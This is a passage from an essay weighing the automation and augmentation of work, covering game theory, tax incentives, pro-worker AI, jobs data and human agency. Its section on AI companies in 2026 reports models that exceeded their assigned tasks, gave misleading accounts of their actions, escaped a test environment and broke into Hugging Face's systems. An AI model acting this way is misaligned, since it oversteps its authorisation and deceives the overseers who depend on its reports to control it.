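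Dates and designs look much less fixed. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, his reply to Mechanize, points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The Maya built a causeway more than sixty miles long without carts to run on it. The usual explanation is that the region had no suitable draught animals, but Drago thinks people could have used wheelbarrows, and notes that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry loads rather than pull carts. Determinists can reply that Mexico did eventually adopt the wheel. Drago objects that this reply makes the theory impossible to test, since any neglected technology can count as one whose time has not come.

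He is right about that, but his example does little to support his argument about competition. The Aztecs could do without the wheel partly because their neighbours did too.

Renewable energy supports Drago's argument better. Solar power was once far too expensive to compete with coal. Governments subsidised it because they were worried about the climate, manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as production grew, and in many places solar can now compete on cost. If every doubling of production cuts the cost by 20 per cent, ten doublings reduce it to about 11 per cent of where it started. So which design is cheapest can depend on which one people bought earlier. Drago hopes the same will happen with AI that augments people, and calls for "differential technological development", which means speeding up the technologies one wants relative to those one fears.

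In 2025 Drago was also hopeful because agents were so unreliable that augmentation was more useful. That reason is weaker now, since by August 2026 programming agents were good enough for Anthropic to stop requiring, by default, that Claude Code's users approve each action. Drago's plan also relies on companies having a reason to sell tools to ordinary people, which they have only while those people have money to spend. He warns that this market could shrink if automation puts many of them out of work first.

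Barnett and colleagues also have to assume that the date of full automation can change, because they want to hasten it. Their own account therefore leaves people a choice about speed. They argue for moving faster because they say automation will bring cures and wealth, and those are moral reasons.

Even when a technology is certain to exist, how people use it can vary. Many states have nuclear weapons or could build them, but nobody has used one in war since 1945, and the world's stockpile is far smaller than at its Cold War peak. The list of failed bans is also selective. China kept silk-making from spreading west for centuries, despite great incentives to steal it. The secret eventually got out, but a delay that long matters a good deal to the people who live during it. The argument also depends on governments remaining as bad at acting together as they have been, which isn't inevitable.

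Markoff's question is about design and use. Someone certain that fully autonomous systems will exist some day can still ask whether a particular hospital should install one. Determinists can deny that the hospital has a choice only if competition would force it to install one, and that depends on what each option would cost.

### A game for two firms

Two hypothetical firms, A and B, sell the same service. Each can either augment its staff or automate their work, and the table shows the resulting profits.

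| | B augments | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A augments** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A automates** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B augments, A earns 4 by automating and 3 by augmenting. If B automates, A earns 2 by automating and 1 by augmenting. So A does better by automating in either case, and the same is true of B. In what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, they both automate and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had augmented.

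The managers in this example could prefer augmentation and still automate, but the dilemma doesn't by itself make premise 2 false. A firm that augments alone earns 1 instead of 2. If the 1 represents a smaller profit, the owners can choose to accept it, as some people choose lower-paid work they believe in. But if it represents bankruptcy, a firm that wants to survive can't choose augmentation.

The dilemma also depends on the payoffs. It disappears if automating alone pays less than 3 and augmenting alone pays more than 2, because each firm then does better by augmenting, whatever the other does. That could happen if customers distrusted a system running unattended, or if enough of them would pay extra to deal with a person. It could also happen if skilled staff kept finding improvements, as Markoff said they did at Toyota, or if a tax or safety rule made automation more expensive.

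Suppose only one number changes, and automating alone pays 2.5. Each firm now wants to do whatever the other does. If A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will augment, A can expect

3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from augmenting, and

2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p* from automating.

Augmenting is better for a firm only if it is more than two thirds sure that its rival will also augment. A firm that is 60 per cent sure will automate, even though both firms would be better off if they trusted each other.

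Believing that a technology is inevitable can therefore help to bring it about. In *Making AI Inevitable*, published some months before Mechanize's essay, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that if artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks) does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They trace this thinking to the computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who held that competitors would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first. They also find the belief in inevitability hard to justify with certainty. It requires that machines can be intelligent in the relevant sense, that long-run trends will continue, and that progress will keep accelerating, although one study they cite found that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

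Their point about belief applies only to the second version of the game. In the first, the prisoner's dilemma, whatever A believes about B, it earns exactly 1 more by automating, so persuading its managers that the future is open would not change their decision. Which version AI companies are playing depends on the real payoffs, which nobody outside the companies knows, and the companies may not know them either.

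Repetition can help as well. Suppose the firms in the original table choose again every year, and each values next year's profit at a fraction *w* of this year's. Each promises to augment for as long as the other does, and to automate for ever after if the other breaks the agreement. Keeping to it is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). Breaking it is worth 4 in the first year and 2 in every later year, or 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping the agreement pays when

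3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*)

which simplifies to *w* ≥ ½. Two firms that care about next year at least half as much as this one can hold back without trusting each other's motives. They do have to be able to see what the other is doing, and agreements get harder to keep as more firms join.

The calculation also assumes that the firms will compete again next year. If automating first gives a firm a lead that its rival can never close, the threat of later punishment won't deter it. So it matters a great deal whether full automation gives a quick and overwhelming advantage, as Barnett and colleagues believe. They could also argue that the 2 in the corner of the table is wrong. If each firm earns 5 when both automate, they face no dilemma, and only a value not counted in profit could give them a reason to hold back.

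The table leaves out workers and customers. Two firms that agreed to avoid a cheaper method might be protecting their staff, or they might be keeping their prices up, and competition authorities would probably suspect the latter. The example assumes that joint restraint is better for the two firms, but whether it is better for everyone else depends on how one weighs cheaper services against what the staff would lose.

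### "Someone else would build it"

An engineer at one of these firms might accept all this and say that refusing to build the system would make no difference, because somebody else would build it. That is sometimes true, but she is still responsible for more than people who make this argument tend to assume.

Suppose that her firm's refusal would delay a system by six months, and that the system will put 2,000 people out of work. By building it, the firm takes 1,000 years of employment from them. That is much less than if no one else could build the system, but it is still a harm. The firm's credit for any benefits shrinks in the same way, because they too arrive only six months sooner. If rivals would have produced the medical cures that Barnett and colleagues expect, Mechanize can claim credit only for producing them earlier. It cannot discount the harm because rivals would have caused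 it anyway and still count the benefits in full.

Ten firms developing autonomous AI might each say truthfully that the other nine would go ahead without them. If that excused each firm, nobody would be responsible for what they built together. We don't accept this excuse elsewhere. A man who steals an unlocked bicycle is still responsible for the theft, even if the next passer-by would have taken it.

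Drago compares "the incentives made me do it" with "I was just following orders". The comparison is harsh on someone who builds warehouse software. The soldier was ordered to do something plainly wrong, but the engineer may believe that automation is good. Still, Drago is right that an incentive explains a decision without justifying it. He also notices that Mechanize is recruiting. Few people can do this work, so the company can hardly believe that it makes no difference whether they join.

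The best form of the excuse is that a careful firm should build the system because a careless one would do it worse. That can be a good reason, but it assumes the system could turn out differently depending on who builds it. Anyone who gives this reason has therefore accepted that the design is still open.

### Did cost choose the machine tools?

David Noble's 1984 history of machine tools, *Forces of Production*, offers a test of whether competition leaves a choice. Record/playback, which copied a machinist's movements, lost to numerical control, which followed a programmer's instructions. General Electric had a working record/playback system in the late 1940s, but industry put its effort into numerical control. Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control because it moved knowledge of the job from the machinist to the office.

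The US Air Force paid for the development of numerical control at MIT, and in the 1950s it paid to put the machines into its contractors' factories. They were too expensive and complicated for most small workshops. The decisive customer was the military, which wanted high-performance aircraft and could give less weight to cost. If competition had selected the cheaper method, one would expect private buyers to have tried both and kept the more profitable one, which isn't what happened in the early years.

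Noble's critics reply that the Air Force had a sound technical reason to choose programming over recording. A recording can only repeat what a machinist has already cut, and the new aircraft needed large curved parts that were very hard to make by hand. When the design changed, a programmer could alter a few instructions, whereas a machinist might have to make the part again. On this view, recording was never a real substitute for programming in the work that mattered most.

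Both accounts can be partly right. Numerical control was probably the better choice for wing panels, but that doesn't explain why industry neglected record/playback for the many simpler parts that machinists were already making well. Nobody can say what record/playback would have cost after thirty years of development, because nobody funded that development. The case is decent evidence that competition didn't decide between the two technologies in the 1950s, but weak evidence that record/playback would have won a fair contest.

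Determinists can point out that once microprocessors were cheap, computer-controlled machine tools spread to small workshops with no Air Force money behind them, so something like numerical control would probably have arrived anyway. But these computers sat on the machine, where a machinist could write or correct the program. Some firms gave machinists that work and others kept it in the office, even though they were buying similar machines in similar markets.

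A firm can also choose a design that costs it money, as Cyrus McCormick did to break his moulders' union. His case shows how much freedom a profitable company can have in choosing a design, but it doesn't show that the company will use that freedom well.

### What AI companies did in 2026

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. In internal tests, though, the model went beyond the tasks researchers had set and gave misleading accounts of what it had done. OpenAI dropped the release in late September. In *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, the Romanian agency Mediafax reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems,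 said the model had improved in some ways, such as avoiding work less often, but had not met the company's standard for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done.

OpenAI had already slowed down once that summer. In July some of its models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, OpenAI then stopped one kind of training for two weeks and said it was ready to slow down again if it could not guarantee enough control.

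So a leading company in a fierce market could hold back a more autonomous product and survive, but the restraint was brief. On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the model for customers' hardest projects. In that announcement, OpenAI also claimed to have beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems and had only recently resumed it, after cutting off the models' internet access.

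Barnett and colleagues could fit all of this into their theory, since they accept that people can delay a technology. OpenAI's decision is also a poor test of whether a company will give up profit for a moral reason. Few businesses want an agent that exceeds its authority and then misreports what it did, so a manager who cared only about sales might have cancelled the release too. But the episode is relevant to Gwern's proof, which assumed an agent that had learned when not to act. GPT-6.1 Astra had not learned this reliably enough to satisfy OpenAI, which for about two months judged the older model the better one to sell.

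Anthropic's conduct looks more like that of a firm in the two-firm game that expects to earn 1 by holding back alone. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities, and dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

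In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He unilaterally committed the company to admitting outside evaluators, but called for coordination across the industry and between governments on the speed of development. Bloomberg notes that OpenAI has also said pacing development would make sense. If both companies mean it, they would each prefer joint restraint to the race they are in, but they lack a way to rely on each other. They may not mean it, since a company risks very little by calling for a collective slowdown while nobody is organising one.

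Both companies were also arguing about how fast to build autonomous systems, and neither proposed building tools instead. Markoff thought it would be remarkable for a Silicon Valley company to turn down a profitable technology on ethical grounds. OpenAI did give one up for two months, but because it didn't work properly.

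## Incentives, public policy and who decides

A milder economic answer to Markoff is that companies could build something else and survive, but they mostly build what prices and incentives reward. On this view, to learn why a company automates, one should look at its costs before its engineers' morals. Premise 2 still holds, because an incentive makes one design more attractive without ruling out the others. But companies don't set all these prices themselves, so other people may share in the choice.

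### Why imitating people is tempting

The title of *The Turing Trap*, by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022), refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine's answers could pass for a person's. A machine that imitates people well can also replace them at work, and Brynjolfsson worries that this will weaken their bargaining power, because a firm has to share its gains with workers only if it can't do without them. A fully automated economy might still pay everyone generously, but if those who controlled the machines stopped paying, the people who depended on the money could do little about it. The "trap" is that people without power would have no way to improve their position.

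Part of a worker's power comes from knowledge that an employer cannot own. An experienced insurance clerk knows which claims look wrong, and the insurer needs her cooperation to use what she knows. Once software can recognize those claims, the insurer can own that knowledge and copy it. Brynjolfsson draws on the economic theory of incomplete contracts, in which whoever controls an essential asset gets more income and more say in decisions.

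He thinks three groups are drawn to imitation for different reasons. Technologists like it because they know a task is possible if people already do it. Imitation also gives professors manageable projects for their graduate students, and it lets engineers answer philosophers who list things computers will never do. Businesspeople like it because a manager can swap a machine into one task and measure the result without reorganising anything else. Labour is also almost every company's largest cost, and many investors prefer firms that can grow without hiring.

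The third group, policymakers, have taxed work more heavily than capital. In 2021, the top federal rate in America was 37 per cent on labour income and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson imagines two ventures that each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. The second generates far less tax revenue because it has no wages to tax. That lost revenue doesn't explain why an owner would prefer the second venture, since both make the same profit and may pay the same corporate tax. The incentive to automate comes earlier, when the firm compares the cost of a worker with the cost of a machine.

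### How a tax can reverse the choice

Suppose a firm can give a task to a worker with an AI tool, at a cost of 100, or to a machine, at a cost of 110. The government taxes labour at 28 per cent and machines at 5 per cent.

| | Worker with AI tool | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before tax | 100 | 110 |
| Tax | 28 | 5.50 |
| Cost to the firm | 128 | 115.50 |

The firm picks the machine and saves 12.50, although the machine uses 10 more in resources. Its managers don't need an opinion about replacing people to make that choice. If labour and the machine were taxed at the same rate, the worker would be cheaper whatever the rate. With labour taxed at 28 per cent and the machine at 5 per cent, the machine is cheaper for the firm as long as it costs less than 128/1.05, or about 122, before tax.

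These invented rates are close to the real ones. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 per cent, and equipment and software at about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reforms. A 2025 act let companies deduct the whole cost of such investments at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) puts the resulting corporate rates at 3.3 per cent on equipment and 1.8 per cent on software. It measures the share of a new investment's return that goes in tax over the investment's life, so its figures aren't exactly comparable with the earlier estimates.

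The example also simplifies these taxes by adding each one to the cost. In the economists' model, the labour tax is a share of what the firm pays, so for a worker to keep 100 after a 28 per cent tax, the firm must pay 100/0.72, or about 139. The capital tax applies only to the owner's return after subtracting the machine's loss of value. If 30 of the machine's 110 is that return, a 5 per cent tax raises it to 30/0.95, or about 31.60, and the machine costs the firm about 112. The gap between the two costs is therefore wider than in the table.

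Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18 per cent on labour and 27 per cent on capital. Moving to them would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 per cent and raise employment by 4 per cent. A worker and a machine cost the firm nearly the same for the affected tasks, so leaving them to people loses little output. But the gain in welfare is also small, equivalent to 0.38 per cent more consumption. These figures are uncertain, and the direction of the tax bias seems better established than its effect. An earlier draft, which Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020) summarises, put the ideal rates at 9 and 22 per cent and the rise in employment at 6.5 per cent.

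Critics dispute even the direction of the proposed tax changes. ITIF (2020), a technology-policy think tank, rejects the comparison of tax rates in a related MIT report and argues that taxing machinery more would lower wage growth. The Tax Foundation objects that the economists' example of self-checkout machines leaves out the useful work that cashiers could do instead. That objection is fair for cashiers who find such work, but the case for changing the taxes is strongest where displaced workers can't easily find any.

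Tax also doesn't favour machines in every way. The Congressional Research Service puts the tax rate on a company's spending on skills specific to its own business at 1.8 per cent, the same as for software. But Brynjolfsson points out a different problem with training. A trained worker can leave for a competitor, so the company that paid may get only part of the benefit. Taxes also affect the choice between a machine and a worker only when their costs are close. A machine that costs 60 will be cheaper than a worker who costs 100 under any plausible tax system.

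### Which technologies are good for workers?

Taxing labour less would encourage firms to hire, but a government would still need a way to decide which technologies to support. As a test, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They also sort technological change into five categories.

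| Category | Example | Effect on the value of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Uncertain |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Uncertain |
| Automating | A robot installs the cable | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | A pulse oximeter lets a technician measure blood oxygen | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts |
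| New task-creating | Fibre-optic networks need trained installers | Rises |

A better tool isn't necessarily good for the person using it. Suppose an electrician installs 10 cables a day at $30 each, and a new tool lets her install 20. If every electrician buys one and competition pushes the price down to $14 a cable, her customers gain, but her earnings fall from $300 a day to $280. This tool would count as augmentation in Markoff's sense, but it needn't be pro-worker.

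Acemoglu and colleagues argue that only technology that creates new tasks is unambiguously pro-worker, because it creates demand for expertise that hardly anyone has yet. It doesn't reduce the value of anyone's existing skills, and it increases the share of all tasks that workers do. One of their hypothetical tools trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with few established technicians to undercut. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940.

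"Unambiguously" is too strong, though, even by their own account. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, but mostly in warehousing and delivery, work that people can learn quickly and that pays little as a result. New tasks can also benefit workers as a group without helping the people who lost the old ones. After 1980, automation displaced many factory and office workers, while much of the new work went to professionals, technicians and managers, who often had far more education.

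Acemoglu and colleagues argue that several market failures stop firms from buying such technology, even if it is good for workers and lets firms offer new products. One arises when workers earn more than they could elsewhere because the firm depends on what they know. Suppose a firm produces 100 of value, of which workers get 50 and shareholders 50. Automation would cut the total to 90, but the workers, now easy to replace, would get only 25. Shareholders would get 65, so they would gain 15 even though the two groups together would lose 10. Cyrus McCormick seems to have had a similar aim when he bought inferior moulding machines to break a union.

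Developers have their own reasons to prefer automation. The leading AI companies already know how to build and sell it, and start-ups build what those companies will buy. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an "ideological vision" in computer science, which treats machines that exceed all human abilities as the field's highest goal. Tax reform wouldn't remove this vision or the technologists' love of imitation, because neither is a matter of prices.

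Acemoglu and colleagues admit that no authoritative estimates of the underinvestment exist and that their evidence is anecdotal. In their Brookings paper they write that the failures "lead to" underinvestment, but in the working-paper abstract they write only that the failures "may lead to" it, which fits the evidence better.

They suggest nine policies for governments, including buying tools that support nurses and teachers, funding research on collaboration between people and AI, and taxing labour and software more equally. Governments could also break up concentrated markets, give workers a say in how companies use AI, and protect workers whose expertise companies use as training data. Another suggestion is to relax professional licensing, so that a nurse with good AI tools could do more of what only doctors may do now.

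### Gans's objection

Joshua Gans, one of the economists who argued that automating one worker's task can augment another's, doubts that anybody knows what pro-worker AI is. He thinks the definition contains a paradox. Expertise is valuable because it is scarce, so a technology that makes more people capable will tend to make their expertise less valuable. Universal literacy made reading and writing less valuable to the few who already could, and Gans points out that his own teaching as a professor also makes expertise less scarce, yet nobody says that schools are bad for workers.

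A technology can meet both halves of this paradoxical definition because demand for a skill can grow faster than the number of people who have it. Data science, for example, became a more common skill and still paid well. The job title "data scientist" dates from 2008, and in 2024 about 246,000 Americans held the job, with median earnings of $113,000.

The point about schools is harder to answer. Acemoglu and colleagues say that a technology can fail their test and still be socially desirable, and they could put mass literacy in that group. But a government that knows a technology isn't pro-worker then still doesn't know whether to discourage it. Their proposal on licensing raises the same problem. AI that lets nurses do some of the work of doctors is expertise-leveling, and they classify the effect of such technology on workers as ambiguous. The case for it depends on what patients and nurses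 gain and what doctors lose, and deciding whether the technology is pro-worker doesn't settle how to weigh those against each other.

Gans also complains that the policies have no obvious connection to any market failure. This is unfair to equal taxation, which responds to a measured difference in tax rates, and to competition policy, which responds to the claim that a few large companies steer what start-ups build. The complaint is fairer when applied to general advice such as building up AI expertise in government. His objection that nobody can predict a technology's effects is also good. For example, Acemoglu and colleagues think an AI tool for teachers could lead schools to hire more teachers, but it might instead let less qualified people teach.

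"Pro-worker" is therefore a poor rule for approving designs in advance, though it can reasonably describe a result that people look for afterwards. It also leaves out customers, so a government would still have to weigh a tool's savings for householders against its effect on electricians' wages.

### What has happened to jobs

If automation and augmentation affect workers differently, employment data should show it. Using records from ADP, a large American payroll company, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers had held steady. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than augments it.

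Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated the paper with data to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of young workers in exposed occupations was now 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. For example, if employment had grown from 100 to 110 in the less exposed occupations, a 19 per cent gap would put it at about 89 in the exposed ones, so the figure is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. According to Fortune (2026), the pattern remained when Brynjolfsson excluded the whole technology industry and when he separated out the effects of remote work.

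The evidence that AI caused the gap is weaker. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early and descriptive rather than causal. The pattern weakens when they control for education, some of it predates generative AI, and it is stronger in ADP's data than in national surveys. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in America and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so something else probably contributed.

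The split between automation and augmentation came from Anthropic's data on how people used its chatbot Claude, which distinguish handing over a whole task from working through it with the chatbot's help. It therefore compares two ways of using the same product. Occupations where people hand over whole tasks may also have the simplest work, and might have lost junior jobs however the tools were designed. The finding is consistent with automation hurting young workers more than augmentation does, but it can't show that different tools would have saved their jobs.

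### Does augmentation pay better?

Brynjolfsson goes further and claims that augmentation creates more value than automation in the long run. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek myth, had built machines 3,500 years ago to do every job Greeks did, including herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have lived in leisure, but still with only clay pots, horse-drawn carts and bloodletting. Most of the value created since then came from goods that even ancient kings lacked. He also points out that Amazon changed how people find and buy books instead of putting robot cashiers in bookshops.

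The story works because the machines copy every job except invention. Inventing is a task too, and a machine that could do it might give the Greeks penicillin without any human help. The history Brynjolfsson cites is mixed evidence. Median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, and he credits augmentation with most of the progress, but mechanised looms also made cloth cheaper during those two centuries. He adds a 2018 finding that machine learning could not do every task in any of 950 occupations, but this describes what machines could do then. The claim that new goods matter more than cheaper old ones is well supported, but it doesn't follow that people will always have to help make them.

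Even if he is right about value, a firm may not receive it. Suppose automation brings a firm 10 a year starting next year, while augmentation brings nothing for three years and then 15 a year for good. If *r* is the yearly return that the firm requires on its money, augmentation is worth more when

15/(1 + *r*)³ > 10

which holds when *r* is below about 14.5 per cent. A firm that requires 20 per cent will automate. If competitors copy the new product or hire away the trained staff, so that the firm keeps only 10 of the 15, it should automate at any positive *r*. Society could still be better off with augmentation.

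Where augmentation is more profitable for the firm, the same design can be best for both profit and ethics. Markoff's "new moral calculus" would then make little difference, because a greedy company and a conscientious one would build the same thing. The choice would still involve a value judgement, but an easy one. The agreement would also be limited to money. A tool could raise a firm's profits and its workers' wages while directing their work all day, and neither figure would show whether the workers minded.

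### From the engineer to the legislator

Markoff told Zicari that designers would decide, and sometimes they do. In 2024, software developers at a Chinese delivery platform noticed that couriers with hearing impairments struggled because they had to phone customers to get into buildings. The developers added a chatbot that turned the couriers' text into speech and the customers' speech into text. As Acemoglu and colleagues recount, the gap in customer reviews closed, and these couriers, who tended to have more experience, began to outperform the others.

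More often, the managers who buy a system decide what it is for. One AI assistant advises cleaners at a social enterprise on tasks such as removing a grease stain, and uses a camera to check that they have finished the job. Amazon uses an app to hire, monitor and dismiss its Flex delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two systems are technically similar and say the difference is "intention rather than technology". They admit that an employer might profit more from using the cleaners' assistant for surveillance. Its engineers can't prevent every misuse, but they can make surveillance harder, for example by showing the camera's results to the cleaner and not storing them for her manager.

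Workers can sometimes impose their own choice. Hollywood's screenwriters had welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but in 2023 they went on a long strike, partly to resist AI that might do the writing. Individual users usually have less power. A programmer, for example, may be able to choose only among the approval settings a company offers.

Legislators influence all these decisions through taxes, rules and spending. In 2023, government insurance programmes paid for 43 per cent of America's $4.9 trillion in health spending, and public money covers 92 per cent of spending on its schools. After a 2009 law rewarded hospitals for adopting electronic records and penalised those that didn't, the share using them rose from about 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent within a decade. With that much buying power, a government could choose whether to pay for AI systems that nurses direct or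 ones that replace nurses.

### Is the choice political rather than ethical?

Because the choice affects so many people, a critic might call it political rather than ethical. Ethics, on this view, is about how a person should act, whereas dividing work between people and machines shifts power from some groups to others. Reasonable people disagree about whether the result is fair, and an engineer in California has no special right to settle that for a country's nurses. The critic would therefore want the choice made through a legitimate procedure, one that people can accept even when they lose, such as legislation or collective bargaining.

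Suppose the designer of the hospital's screening system thinks a missed disease is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and builds that number into a product that screens a whole country. The number may be a good one, but the patients never agreed to let her set it. A health authority that answers to an elected government has a better claim to set the number, even if it picks a worse one.

This view is more urgent if, as Brynjolfsson thinks, concentrated wealth tends to become concentrated political power. He compares AI with free trade, where economists proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners gained power and went back on the bargain. If automation weakens workers before a vote on how to share its benefits, they may have little influence on the result.

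The political reading is right about who should make many of these decisions, but they are still ethical decisions. A legislator who votes on a tax that favours machines is making a value judgement on a matter of moral importance. Calling a procedure legitimate is also a value judgement, because it is a claim about what people owe those who disagree with them.

Designers also have duties of their own. Parliaments don't vote on details such as whether a nurse's screen shows the reason for an alarm, so the people who build the screen must decide. They usually learn of a fault before any regulator does, and sometimes no law covers it yet. Similarly, doctors in a public health service work under laws and budgets that politicians set, but they still owe their patients honesty and care.

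Politics changes some of those duties. If an elected government has decided to automate a service, an engineer who opposes the decision may argue against it in public or refuse to work on the system, but she shouldn't secretly sabotage it. If the government hasn't decided, she can at least tell buyers what control the system takes from their staff and make that control easy to restore. Her employer has duties too. Companies lobby over the taxes and rules they later cite as reasons for automating, and a company that campaigned for a tax break on software can't fairly blame the tax system for its decision to replace people.

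## What the choice does to human agency

An engineer who tells buyers how much control a system takes from their staff assumes that this control is worth having. Premise 3 is a similar assumption about designs in general, that they differ in how they affect human agency, responsibility and dignity. Responsibility partly depends on agency, since it is hard to blame someone for a decision she had no part in.

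Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn made the classic argument about agency in a 1992 paper, *Human Agency and Responsible Computing*. They held that people can be moral agents and that the computers of their day could not, so a system should leave its users able to act as agents. A design fails at this if it puts people into largely mechanical roles, carrying out steps with little sense of their purpose. One of their examples was APACHE, a program that predicted whether intensive-care patients would survive. Doctors were supposed only to consult it, but Friedman and Kahn feared that busy staff would come to follow its predictions almost automatically, and that even an experienced doctor would find it hard to overrule. Cummings's *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* raises a similar worry about military software that weakens its users' sense of moral agency.

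People exercise agency by making decisions and acting on them, but some decisions aren't worth making. A photographer whose phone sets the exposure makes fewer decisions and gets more of the pictures she wants. *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2003) refers to people's ability to decide, plan and act in ways they believe will help them achieve their goals. By that standard, a design that takes a decision away from someone diminishes her agency only if she needed that decision for something she was trying to do.

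People can also lose control when no machine has taken over any of their work. In *User Autonomy*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) describe a colleague, Jim, who welcomed video-conferencing into his office and then found that neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch. For privacy, he attached an index card that he could flip down over the lens and sewed a felt bag to muffle the microphone.

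Researchers use the word "agency" for several things. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (2023) reviews 30 years of work on how people use computers and finds that the word covers a feeling of control, material independence and a person's identity, with little clarity about whether these fit together. The choice between automation and augmentation is easier to assess if we separate control over a particular outcome, the skill to act without the machine, and a population's influence over its institutions. For example, a doctor can have the final say about every patient while her skill fades, and millions of people could each be happy with what they have handed over to machines while collectively losing influence over their institutions.

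### Control over the outcome

Automating decisions in public offices can shift agency from frontline officials to the people who design the systems. In several countries, computer systems do much of the work of deciding on student loans, benefits, speeding tickets and tax returns. A police officer can consider the circumstances and let a driver off with a warning, which a speed camera can't do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) cites research by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, who found that discretion had moved from "street-level" officials to the managers and computer experts who turn the law into algorithms.

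Replacing an official's discretion with a program has mixed effects on citizens. A program applies the same rule to everyone, while an official may be merciful or prejudiced. But a claimant could once argue with the official who decided her case, and the staff she meets now can do little to question or change the result.

A designer can restore some of that control without giving up the automation by letting people appeal to an official. Suppose a system issues 10,000 decisions a year and an official needs 20 minutes to review one. Reviewing them all would take about 3,300 hours. If 300 people appeal, reviewing only their cases takes 100 hours, or 3 per cent of that time. This gives control to the people who want it, except those who don't know they can appeal.

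Having the final say isn't always enough, as Friedman and Kahn suspected. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes experiments in which their accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. Even doctors trained in how AI works followed bad advice. The studies were small or used simulated tasks, so they don't show how often this happens in hospitals.

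Influence alone doesn't diminish agency, though, since doctors also influence one another. *Respecting Human Autonomy in Critical Care Clinical Decision Support* proposes that intensive care software should help a doctor weigh her own values against each other, for example by discussing trade-offs with her. The proposed software would give her more to think about than a bare prediction from APACHE.

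### What workers want to hand over

Workers would resist giving tasks up if losing control of them always felt like a loss. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers about 844 computer-based tasks from 104 occupations. For each task, workers first considered whether they enjoyed it and whether they feared for their jobs. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI system to do the task for them if it could do it completely.

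The average rating was above 3 for 46.1 per cent of the tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, the average was above 3 for only 17.1 per cent of tasks. One participant in that group wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious, but added, "No content creation."

Averages can hide a lot of disagreement. If five workers rate a task 5 and five rate it 2, the average is 3.5, which counts as positive even though half of them only slightly want the automation. An employer who automates the task for all ten helps some of them but takes something from the others.

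A second question was about the level of human involvement, from none (H1) to continuous and essential (H5). The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common answer in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers chose a higher level than AI experts thought necessary for 47.5 per cent of tasks. The two groups agreed on 26.9 per cent, and workers chose a lower level for the rest, about a quarter.

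Shao and colleagues interpret this as a preference for more human agency. But they had asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", not how much workers would like. A clerk who would love to hand over her invoices but expects the software to get them wrong would give a high number. Among workers who had concerns, the most common was distrust of AI's accuracy. Some of the gap may have closed as agents improved after the survey ended in May 2025, even if what workers wanted stayed the same.

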